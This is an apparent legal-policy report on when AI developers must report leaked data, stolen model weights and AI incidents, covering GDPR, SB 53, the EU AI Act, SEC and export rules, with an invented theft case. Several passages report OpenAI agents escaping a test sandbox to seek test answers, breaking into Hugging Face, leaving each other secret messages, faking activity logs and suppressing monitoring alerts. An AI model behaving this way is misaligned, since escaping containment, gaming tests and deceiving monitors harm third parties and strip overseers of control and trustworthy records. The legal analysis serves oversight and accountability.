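On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. The links to the images were not publicly listed. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports that the images came from people who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, and that the agents apparently found them in the company's training data.

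OpenAI worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images and said it was still trying to remove the rest. It separately notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models might have disrupted or entered improperly. The users learned of the leak through a public web page and a post on X. OpenAI said it could not link the images to accounts because it removes account details before training and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

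Removing those details reduces the harm from a leak, but it also prevents the company from warning the people affected. A user who read the announcement could not tell whether their own picture was among the 53. The GDPR allows a public announcement in place of individual notice when individual notice is impossible or disproportionately difficult, so OpenAI's method may have been adequate even if the law required notice.

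Whether the leak exposed personal data depends on the pictures. A clear photograph of a face can identify someone without a name or an account, while an AI-generated landscape usually identifies nobody. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Most American state laws would probably not require notice for an unnamed holiday photograph, but they could for a legible picture of a driving licence.

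OpenAI had no settled practice for this kind of event. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the July intrusion into Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, and only later as part of a wider pattern in its models' behaviour. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing misalignment incidents, in which models act against their developers' intentions. The GDPR has no separate category for these incidents. If an agent discloses personal data without authority, the 72-hour notification period starts when the controller is reasonably certain that this has happened, even if its research staff are handling the matter instead of its security team.

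### What contracts require

Contracts can require notice for material that breach laws don't cover, such as a company's source code or an unpublished manuscript. Contracts also matter more than statutes for business customers, who may have lost no personal data.

A typical confidentiality clause lets the recipient use information only for the purposes of the contract, requires reasonable care, and restricts access to people who need it. It may omit any duty to report a breach, which customers usually get from a separate security-incident clause. The European Commission's standard clauses for controllers and processors, published in 2021, require the processor to report a breach without undue delay and to describe the people affected, the likely consequences and the response. Many companies negotiate a fixed deadline, often 24, 48 or 72 hours.

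Early notice of a breach is worth having even if it is vague. Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with web analytics, discovered an intrusion on 9 November 2025 and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data set until 25 November. Until then, OpenAI could not have known exactly whose details had been taken. In the first Fireworks breach, according to Greig, hackers took credentials that let customers' software connect to other services. A customer can cancel such credentials within minutes of hearing about the theft.

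Whether a cloud host must report a theft of weights depends largely on the definitions in its contract. In its GDPR addendum, Amazon Web Services promises to notify customers of a breach of its own security that affects personal data they have uploaded. Google Cloud's data processing terms cover customers' data more generally. If the invented developer's weights contain no personal data, a theft caused by a flaw in the host's security would fall outside Amazon's promise in that addendum but within Google's terms. Neither would cover a theft by a contractor who used a valid login, because the contractor would not have breached the host's security. Google's terms also require customers to report unauthorised use of the service to Google promptly.

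When a contract ends, the Commission's standard clauses require the processor to delete or return the personal data, as the controller chooses, and to certify any deletion. Google allows itself up to 180 days to delete a customer's data. If a stolen archive contains prompts that the developer should have erased a year earlier, the customer can also complain that the developer kept them, unless a court had ordered it to.

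Customers whose records helped to fine-tune a model should check what their contract says about the resulting weights. Under a clause that covers only "customer data", a developer might not have to tell a pharmaceutical company that the model tuned on its research has leaked. A better clause would name the tuned weights, require the developer to keep them apart from other customers' models, and set a date for deleting them.

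Data vendors and publishers care most about whether the original material has leaked. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies speech and text collections to researchers, publishes user agreements that restrict redistribution. News publishers mostly keep their AI licences private, so their requirements are harder to determine, but a publisher would want to know if an outsider had obtained its whole archive. If only the weights have leaked, the developer can argue that none of the publisher's articles have, but that argument depends on whether weights contain their training data.

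An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from a third party's claim. AI developers and cloud hosts commonly offer one for claims that their product infringes intellectual property, which does not help a customer whose prompts have leaked. Amazon's standard agreement also makes its customers cover certain claims about their own content, so a developer that hosts its model with Amazon could end up paying Amazon. Liability caps limit what a customer can recover through other claims. If a law firm pays $60,000 a year for a model and spends $400,000 dealing with leaked client files, a common cap of one year's fees would leave it $340,000 short. Large customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches.

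### The notices in the invented case

Suppose the archive holds prompts from business and individual users in Europe, and some from California. An outside testing firm wrote part of the archive, and the model was tuned partly on a European insurer's records. The developer uses its own copy of the archive for safety work, so it is the controller for that copy. The archive was not encrypted.

| Recipient | If the weights hold no personal data | If the weights hold personal data |
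|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | Notice about the archive | Notice about the archive, and about the weights unless a risk is unlikely |
| Individuals in the EU | Those at high risk from the archive | The same people, plus anyone at high risk from the weights |
| European business customers | Those with prompts in the archive, as their contracts require | The same customers |
| The insurer | Only if its contract covers the tuned weights | Notice under the GDPR if the developer held its data as a processor, and under any contract that applies |
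| California residents | Those whose listed data are in the archive | Probably nobody else |
| The testing firm | Notice under its contract | The same |
| Cloud host | Notice of any unauthorised use of its service that the contract covers | The same |

If the developer confirms on the third day that the contractor copied the archive, it must send its first report to the authority by the sixth day, four days before the files become public. At that point the developer may reasonably judge the risk to many users as moderate, because one known person has the prompts. Once anyone can search them, the developer has to reconsider that judgement, update the authority and perhaps write to thousands more people. A developer that first learns of the leak from the public posting has until the thirteenth day to report it.

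The notices in the second column are much harder to send. The developer has no index of the people whose details might be in the model's trillion weights, so it could reach most of them only through a public announcement. Many would face little extra danger, since an attacker would have to run the model, extract the details and work out whether they were true, and much of the information may already be on the web. The insurer's customers could be at greater risk if the tuning records included unpublished medical claims.

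The developer may also resist reporting the weights because the report could count as an admission that they contain personal data. People could then ask it to correct or erase their details in the copy it still has, which may be technically difficult. It can reduce this problem by reporting the weights as a precaution and stating that it disputes whether they contain personal data.

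## The view that a leak is a public-safety incident

A data breach notice goes to people whose details were in the stolen files. A leaked model that is good at finding software flaws also endangers hospitals and water companies that never used it and have no data in those files. The developer can't notify all of them and may not know which are most exposed. People who see a leak mainly as a safety problem therefore want developers to tell the government, regardless of whose data the files contain.

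### Why a government would want to know

A developer usually knows far more than any government about what its model can do, especially with the safeguards off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that companies may be reluctant to reveal serious incidents and that a legal duty to report them would narrow this gap in knowledge.

Early notice is useful because a government can do things that a developer can't. Its intelligence agencies may be able to find out who has the file. It can press software makers to fix the kinds of flaws that the model finds most easily, and tell hospitals and banks to install the fixes. In the invented case, ten days pass between the copying and the public posting, so a warning on the third day would give defenders a week to prepare before the file is posted.

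The government can't recall leaked copies either, and the office that receives a report may lack the staff or authority to act on it. Arnold and Llerena accept that a report has little value if it stays inside a state agency with limited powers. They want states to share what they learn with the federal government, which would normally take the lead on a threat to national security.

### The current duties to report

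Seven sets of rules could require a developer to report the theft of a model, though only four of them deal specifically with AI.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
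| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Also a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | The same | 5 days for such a breach; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that causes death or injury, and three other kinds of incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
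| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The SEC and the public | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material | No fixed sum; the SEC can bring a case |
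| US defence contracts | Cyber incident affecting protected military information or the systems that hold it | Defense Department | 72 hours | Contract remedies, and damages for any false claims |
| CIRCIA (once its final rule takes effect) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure company | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Subpoena, then court enforcement |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the invented model took twenty times that. The developer must report serious incidents, but the Act defines these by their results, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't clearly qualify.

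The code of practice fills this gap. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter lists the exfiltration of weights among the breaches that signatories must report. They must report within five days of learning that their model was involved, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, which also requires adequate security for the model and the machines that hold it. Reporting a theft may therefore lead the Commission to ask whether the developer neglected that duty. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

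American state law is much narrower. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copies a model and uses it quietly, the developer has nothing to report. The other three kinds of incident are:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
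- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these requires no actual harm. An AI agent that copied its own weights out by deceiving the developer's monitors might therefore trigger a report, while a contractor who copied the same file would not.

SB 53 applies to any developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *California's newly signed AI law*. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face this penalty, and they must also publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Breaking the framework carries the same fine, and a theft could show that a developer broke it even if nobody has to report the theft.

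New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have covered the theft of weights even if nobody was injured, provided the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that definition with California's, which Arnold and Llerena also find in Illinois's SB 315. From January, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but the short list of reportable incidents will be the same.

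Item 1.05, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced in 2023 to protect investors, requires listed companies to publicly describe material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay. A leak of the weights of its best closed model would be material for most AI developers, though perhaps not for a conglomerate that earns most of its money elsewhere. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

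The defence rule comes from a standard clause in military contracts, which also requires the contractor to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The rule would rarely cover a general-purpose model's weights unless the developer had tuned them on protected military information or kept them on a system that held such information.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026, so a developer should check the rule's status before relying on the last row of the table. The 2024 draft would cover most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology. It would require them to report a substantial loss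 of confidentiality even if nobody was harmed, which makes it the American rule best suited to a quiet theft of weights.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face. The incident was not a theft of models, but it is the best test so far of the laws on AI incidents. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

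The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer data sets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data, and it quarantined the weights of the internal research model that was mainly responsible.

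Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

According to International Business Times, an OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission, and staff who responded to an alert on 27 June decided not to halt the evaluation. These earlier signs matter for any deadline that runs from discovery. A Californian report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion, if the June alert had counted as discovering a reportable incident, or on 4 August if counted from 20 July.

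California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. A deputy director of the office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The intrusion injured no one, so only the provision on deceptive models could apply.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not trying to provoke an attack on another company.

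In July, Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone. Evidence emerged on 26 August, after the hearing. Mission Local reports that the research group METR investigated and found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

It is harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that it caused limited financial damage and no physical harm. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The question is harder to settle than the state's answer suggests. Companies are also unlikely to report promptly when it takes this much argument to establish that they have a duty to report.

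None of the other American rules clearly applied. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, both companies were privately held, and neither has publicly reported losing military information. The EU code is the rule most likely to have required a report, because OpenAI had signed it and its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks as well as stolen weights. However, the EU AI Act's duties generally apply to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part. In any case, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

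According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the intrusion. The public, however, had to rely on what OpenAI chose to reveal. On 24 July the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and it published the report a month later. It also let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. A regulator with investigative powers would not have to accept such terms.

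OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also urge California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

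Arnold and Llerena would make model theft reportable even if it has harmed no one. California could do this by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from the first part of its definition. But the definition also covers unauthorised access, so the deletion would require a report whenever an employee opened the weights file without permission, even if they copied nothing. The Office of Emergency Services has said that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A better amendment would drop the injury requirement only when the weights have left the company's systems.

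### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which are older and broader than SB 53. It reports no claims under SB 53 itself.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

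A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Attorney General Bonta argues that this puts critical infrastructure and institutions at risk, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

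The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost each defendant only $200,000, but a court can count misleading statements to the public instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, based on about 240,000 violations.

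OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had since the intrusion published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

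The point about other labs is a weak answer to the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told the public. It is a stronger answer to the nuisance claim, because a court that accepted Bonta's argument might have to treat much of the industry as a nuisance.

A developer could face a similar suit after a leak of weights if, for instance, it kept advertising its security after learning that someone had stolen its best model. But neither law sets a deadline or names an office to notify, so defenders would not get a warning in time under either one.

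### The objection to early reports

Companies often object that a report written in the first few days will contain mistakes and may expose the victim to further attacks. OpenAI's experience supports the point about mistakes. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and that agents had also used accounts on four other services. In August it acknowledged that its response to the early warnings had been inadequate.

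These corrections did little damage, and Hugging Face would have been worse off if OpenAI had waited until August to say anything. A first report can also be very short. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. If writing more would hinder containment, Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice followed by a fuller account.

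The risk that a report will expose the victim depends on who can read it. Developers submit SB 53 reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the state's annual summary of incidents must be anonymous, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Both SB 53 and CIRCIA exempt reports from public-records requests.

The objection is much stronger against the SEC's rule, because anyone can read an 8-K, including the thief. Criminals can also use the rule as leverage. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The US Attorney General can delay a filing, but this is only a partial remedy because the company must persuade the government within days.

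Confidential reports can leak too. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants. An office that collected descriptions of weaknesses at AI companies would attract similar hackers. This is a good reason to leave technical details out of the first report, but the government can still learn from it that a model has leaked and what the model can do.

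Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim in that case, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But he was asking another company to explain its failures. A developer that has lost its own weights has more reason to keep quiet, because it is both the victim and the company whose security failed. Relying on voluntary reports is therefore risky.

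### The invented leak hour by hour

Suppose the contractor starts copying the files at 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 December 2026, and the developer confirms the theft on Sunday morning. The developer offers its model in Europe and New York, has signed the EU code, earns more than $500 million a year, has listed its shares in the United States, and works for the Defense Department.

- Hour 0, Thursday: the copying starts. The developer owes no reports yet, because every deadline depends on what it knows or decides.
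- Hour 72, Sunday: the developer confirms the theft. The EU code's five days begin. If the contractor also reached protected military information, the Defense Department's 72 hours begin too.
- Hour 96, Monday: the developer decides that the theft is material to investors, which starts the SEC's four business days.
- Hour 144, Wednesday: any report to the Defense Department is due. A report to CISA is also due if CIRCIA's final rule is in effect and covers the developer.
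- Hour 192, Friday: the report to the EU AI Office is due, and the developer must file its 8-K by the end of the day.
- Hour 240, Sunday: someone posts the files publicly. The developer should update the authorities it has already told, but it still owes California nothing.

Filing the 8-K would disclose the theft two days before the posting, and the contractor might react by releasing the files sooner. The developer should therefore contact the Justice Department on the Sunday it confirms the theft to ask about delaying the filing. It may also be deciding that day whether to make a voluntary disclosure to the export authorities.

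The Californian deadline starts only if someone is hurt. Suppose that on 10 January 2027, at hour 744, criminals use the leaked model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer learns of it the same day. The RAISE Act is in force by then, so New York's report is due at hour 816. California's is due at hour 1,104, which is 43 days after the developer confirmed the theft. If further attacks could kill more patients, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, but the hospital will probably have called the police already. The developer might also argue that the theft didn't cause the death, because the criminals might have carried out the same attack with another model.

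If an AI agent had moved the weights by deceiving the developer's monitors, the developer might have had to report it to California by hour 432, on 28 December, almost two weeks before the attack on the hospital.

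## Is a stolen model an export, and does a public upload end the controls?

On the Sunday the invented developer confirms the theft, it also has to decide whether to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it may have broken export law itself. The risk arises because the contractor sent the weights from the developer's machines in California to a server abroad, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an export as any transmission out of the United States, without specifying who must make it. A week later the files are on the public internet, and the developer, the host and everyone who downloads a copy need to know whether the EAR still apply.

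### Whether the robbed developer broke export law

The case against the developer is that civil liability doesn't depend on intent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations, reserves prison terms of up to 20 years for people who act wilfully. Civil penalties have no such condition, and in 2025 they could reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeal court accepted, under an earlier statute, that the government could penalise an exporter that had not known it was breaking the rules. The EAR also forbid anyone to cause or "permit" a violation. A developer whose servers sent out 2 TB without a required export licence might therefore seem liable.

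The counterargument is that even liability without intent requires the developer to have done something. BIS largely accepted this in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The rule added section 734.15(b), under which anyone who causes a release of technology or software, with a password or by other means, needs whatever permission an export to the recipient would need. BIS explained that the hacker, not the "unwitting victim", is responsible for a database theft. It took the idea from physical goods, where a company that exports a machine does not cause the buyer's later resale to a third country.

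The rule has no knowledge requirement, so a hacker who uses a found password to download a controlled file can violate the EAR without knowing what the file is.

Section 734.15(b) deals with a "release", and BIS told a commenter in the same rulemaking that a release and a shipment out of the country are separate concepts. Read strictly, the section leaves open who is responsible for the transmission from California. But BIS's explanation covers a hacker who transfers technology "to himself or someone else", and it would make little sense to excuse the victim for the release but blame it for the transmission, because both are the same act of copying.

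BIS would still hold the owner of a database liable if the owner conspired with the thief, or stored the technology there knowing that the thief would take it without a required export licence. Giving someone a password also counts as giving them the technology if the giver knows that doing so will result in an unlicensed release.

For military data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's paperwork allows for the same distinction. *Instructions for Form DS 7787*, from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), which administers ITAR, tells filers to select "voluntary disclosure" for a violation they are responsible for and "notification" for one they are not. A company can therefore report a theft without admitting a violation. The form does not settle which option applies if the company's own security was poor.

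### When the stolen copy is encrypted

Some transfers across a border are not exports. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, a person may send or store unclassified technology or software abroad if strong encryption protects it from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party has the key. A company must use encryption that meets the federal standard, or be able to show that its own method works at least as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rejected "commercially reasonable" encryption as the test. The company also may not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. ITAR has a similar exclusion, in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

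If a developer keeps an encrypted backup in Frankfurt and holds the only key in California, the backup is not an export. An intruder who copies it without the key has not obtained a release of the weights, because access to properly encrypted data is not a release under the EAR. If the Frankfurt host also holds the key, the developer loses the exclusion for encrypted data and has exported the weights to Germany, whether or not anyone steals them.

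This helps less with the copies thieves most want. A model can't normally run on encrypted weights, so the machines serving customers usually hold a readable copy in memory.

The exclusion could help a thief. Suppose the contractor encrypts the weights properly, uploads them to a personal server in Iceland and keeps the only key. The EAR allow the sender and recipient to be the same person and do not require the sender to have any right to the file, so on a literal reading the contractor has not exported anything yet. BIS wrote the exclusion for companies that use cloud storage, and a judge might well refuse to apply it to a theft. Even if it applied, the exclusion would stop protecting the contractor once they decrypted the file in Iceland or gave someone else the key.

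### Neglect, insiders, open servers and agents

BIS excused only an *unwitting* victim, which leaves open what happens when managers knew their security was weak. Every AI developer knows that someone would like to steal its weights, so general awareness can't be enough to remove the excuse. Suppose the security team reports on Thursday that an intruder is copying the file, and executives leave the connection open until Monday to avoid disrupting a product launch. From Thursday the company is no longer unwitting, and it has arguably permitted the export. An audit from the previous year that criticised the storage system is a harder case, but it would probably not be enough, because it describes a weakness rather than an imminent violation.

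The developer would be in a worse position if it had described its security to BIS, for instance in an export licence application. Under the EAR, such statements remain in effect, and whoever made one must correct it immediately on learning that it is no longer true. A developer that dropped the promised safeguards without telling BIS could therefore be liable for its own conduct, even if BIS blamed the thief for the export.

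When an employee copies the file, the employee's purpose matters, because American law generally holds a company responsible for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. An engineer who sends the weights to the Toronto office to finish a test on time has exported them on the company's behalf, even if nobody approved it. The contractor in the invented case was acting against the developer, so the export is most naturally seen as the contractor's own.

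A foreign employee's access to model weights in California may be a deemed export. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical access is not a release, so an engineer whose login could open the weight file, but who only runs the model through an interface, has received nothing controlled. If the engineer copies the file to a personal laptop, the engineer has caused a release under section 734.15(b). That release would rarely need an export licence while the weights are EAR99, and it might not count as a deemed export at all if weights are more like object code than technology. BIS can change this immediately by sending the company a letter. Mayer Brown reported that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign staff.

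If a misconfigured server exposes the weights, there may be no hacker to blame. If the server is abroad, the developer exported the weights when it put them there. If the server is in the United States, leaving them exposed is probably not an export in itself. BIS defines an export of certain encryption software to include making it available for transfer abroad without adequate precautions, but the general definition, which would apply to weights, has no such language. It is less clear whether the developer has exported the weights once someone in Brazil downloads them. The developer can argue that the downloader caused the transfer. BIS could answer that the developer's own server sent the file to someone who hadn't bypassed any security, and that civil liability doesn't require intent.

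The developer's position is weakest when its own AI agent sends the weights abroad. Under the 2016 explanation, responsibility moves from the victim to the person who used the password, but an agent is not a person in law. The closest comparison is backup software that copies files to a foreign data centre because somebody chose the wrong setting. Few people would doubt that the company had exported those files. The developer can reply that it never told the agent to send the weights and had tried to prevent it. That should rule out a criminal charge and reduce a civil penalty, but it would be a poor defence to civil liability, especially if the company knew from earlier incidents that its agents could get around their restrictions. If a customer was running the agent, BIS would have to decide whether the customer or the developer caused the transfer.

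### Whether a thief's upload publishes the file

The EAR's exclusion for published material covers files posted on a public website without restrictions on further dissemination, and its text does not mention the files' owner.

In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to concerns about treating internet posting as publication. One commenter called it a "loophole", because a site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for a post to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS answered that published material is nonetheless outside the EAR. A further commenter noted that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, and said that other laws and regulations dealt with such cases.

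The last answer can be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that the poster could still face a claim under trade-secret law, for example, but the material itself was no longer subject to the EAR. The rest of the section supports this reading. BIS wrote exceptions that keep some encryption software and files for making guns under control after they are posted, so it could have written one for stolen material, but it did not.

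The other reading is that a stolen file still has restrictions on its dissemination because its owner never agreed to release it. BIS said that copyright and ordinary property rights in the physical medium do not count as restrictions, but it did not mention trade secrets. Supporters of this reading can also cite the neighbouring rule on fundamental research, under which results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary. The analogy is weak, however, because that rule concerns material nobody has released yet.

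On the literal reading, a thief could post the weights on an obscure site for an hour, then send them anywhere and claim that they were already published. California's decision in *Bunner* recognised that a brief or obscure posting may not destroy a trade secret, but the EAR do not specify how widely or how long material must be available, or whether it can stop counting as published when a host removes it. BIS's ban on acting with intent to evade the rules could cover a thief who posted the file for this purpose, but it would not cover strangers who downloaded it.

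Publication also doesn't excuse an earlier unlicensed export. If the contractor needed a licence to send the weights abroad on the first day, the violation was complete before anyone posted them.

ITAR is stricter. Its equivalent of "published" is "public domain", which material can enter through bookshops, libraries, open conferences and several other routes. A web upload best fits the route for unlimited distribution in any form, which requires prior approval from the responsible government agency. Weights trained on controlled missile data would therefore remain controlled after a thief posted them.

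In 2015 the State Department proposed to state explicitly that technical data released without authorisation was not in the public domain. Anyone who knew of the unauthorised release would have needed approval to pass the data on. BIS received thirty comments opposing a provision, evidently this one, that was in State's definition but not in the EAR. It replied that the comments concerned ITAR, not its own rule. State left the definition out of the rule it issued in 2016.

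### What a downloader or mirror site may do

The table applies these rules to an American in the United States who finds the posted weights. The two middle columns assume that the file would otherwise be EAR99, and the last column assumes that it contains military technical data. Trade-secret law and sanctions apply separately.

| Action | EAR, if the upload published the file | EAR, if it did not | ITAR, without official approval of the release |
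|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model at home | No export licence needed | No export licence needed | No approval needed if no foreign person receives the data |
| Send a copy to a colleague in Germany | No export licence needed | No export licence needed | State Department approval needed |
| Send a copy to North Korea | No export licence needed | Export licence needed | State Department approval needed |
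| Run a public mirror site | No export licence needed | Export licence may be needed for embargoed places and listed parties | State Department approval needed |

A mirror site that knows the file was stolen faces an extra risk. Section 764.2(e) of the EAR forbids anyone to store, use or transfer an item knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. If the file is now published, the site can argue that the section no longer applies, because it seems to cover only items subject to the EAR. BIS could reply that the section also mentions any item that "has been" exported, and the weights were exported before they were published. The site's argument is better, because the EAR exclude published software from their scope. But a large hosting company would probably remove the file rather than risk a dispute with BIS.

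### Whether to disclose

A developer that believes it has done nothing wrong can still report the theft to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. The EAR encourage but do not require such reports from anyone who learns of a violation. A *voluntary self-disclosure* is for a company that thinks it may have committed a violation itself. In the harder cases above, the developer may not know which kind of report applies.

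Self-disclosure mainly reduces penalties. Under the guidelines attached to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, it generally halves the starting figure BIS uses to calculate a civil penalty. For less serious violations, that figure depends on the value of the transaction, which would be hard to determine for a stolen model because the developer was paid nothing but may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it. Deliberately hiding a significant apparent violation counts against the company.

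According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Voluntary self-disclosure*, BIS gives no credit for a disclosure if it or any other federal agency has already learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. In the invented case, the developer's filing to investors is due on Friday 18 December and the weights become public two days later. The developer should therefore notify BIS in the first few days, and if it also calls the FBI, it should notify BIS on the same day as that call.

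The first notice can be a short email that names a contact and outlines the suspected violation. BIS also accepts a phone call when there is still a chance to keep an item from reaching unauthorised people, which was largely the case in the ten days before the posting. Senior management must know about the disclosure and authorise it.

The developer then has 180 days to send a full account. If it notifies BIS on 13 December 2026, the account is due on 11 June 2027. The developer must explain when and how the violation occurred, identify everyone involved, and give the item's value and classification. It must also attach supporting documents and certify that the account is true. BIS also recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports, so a company reporting a theft may discover that its own engineers have been sending weights to foreign offices for years.

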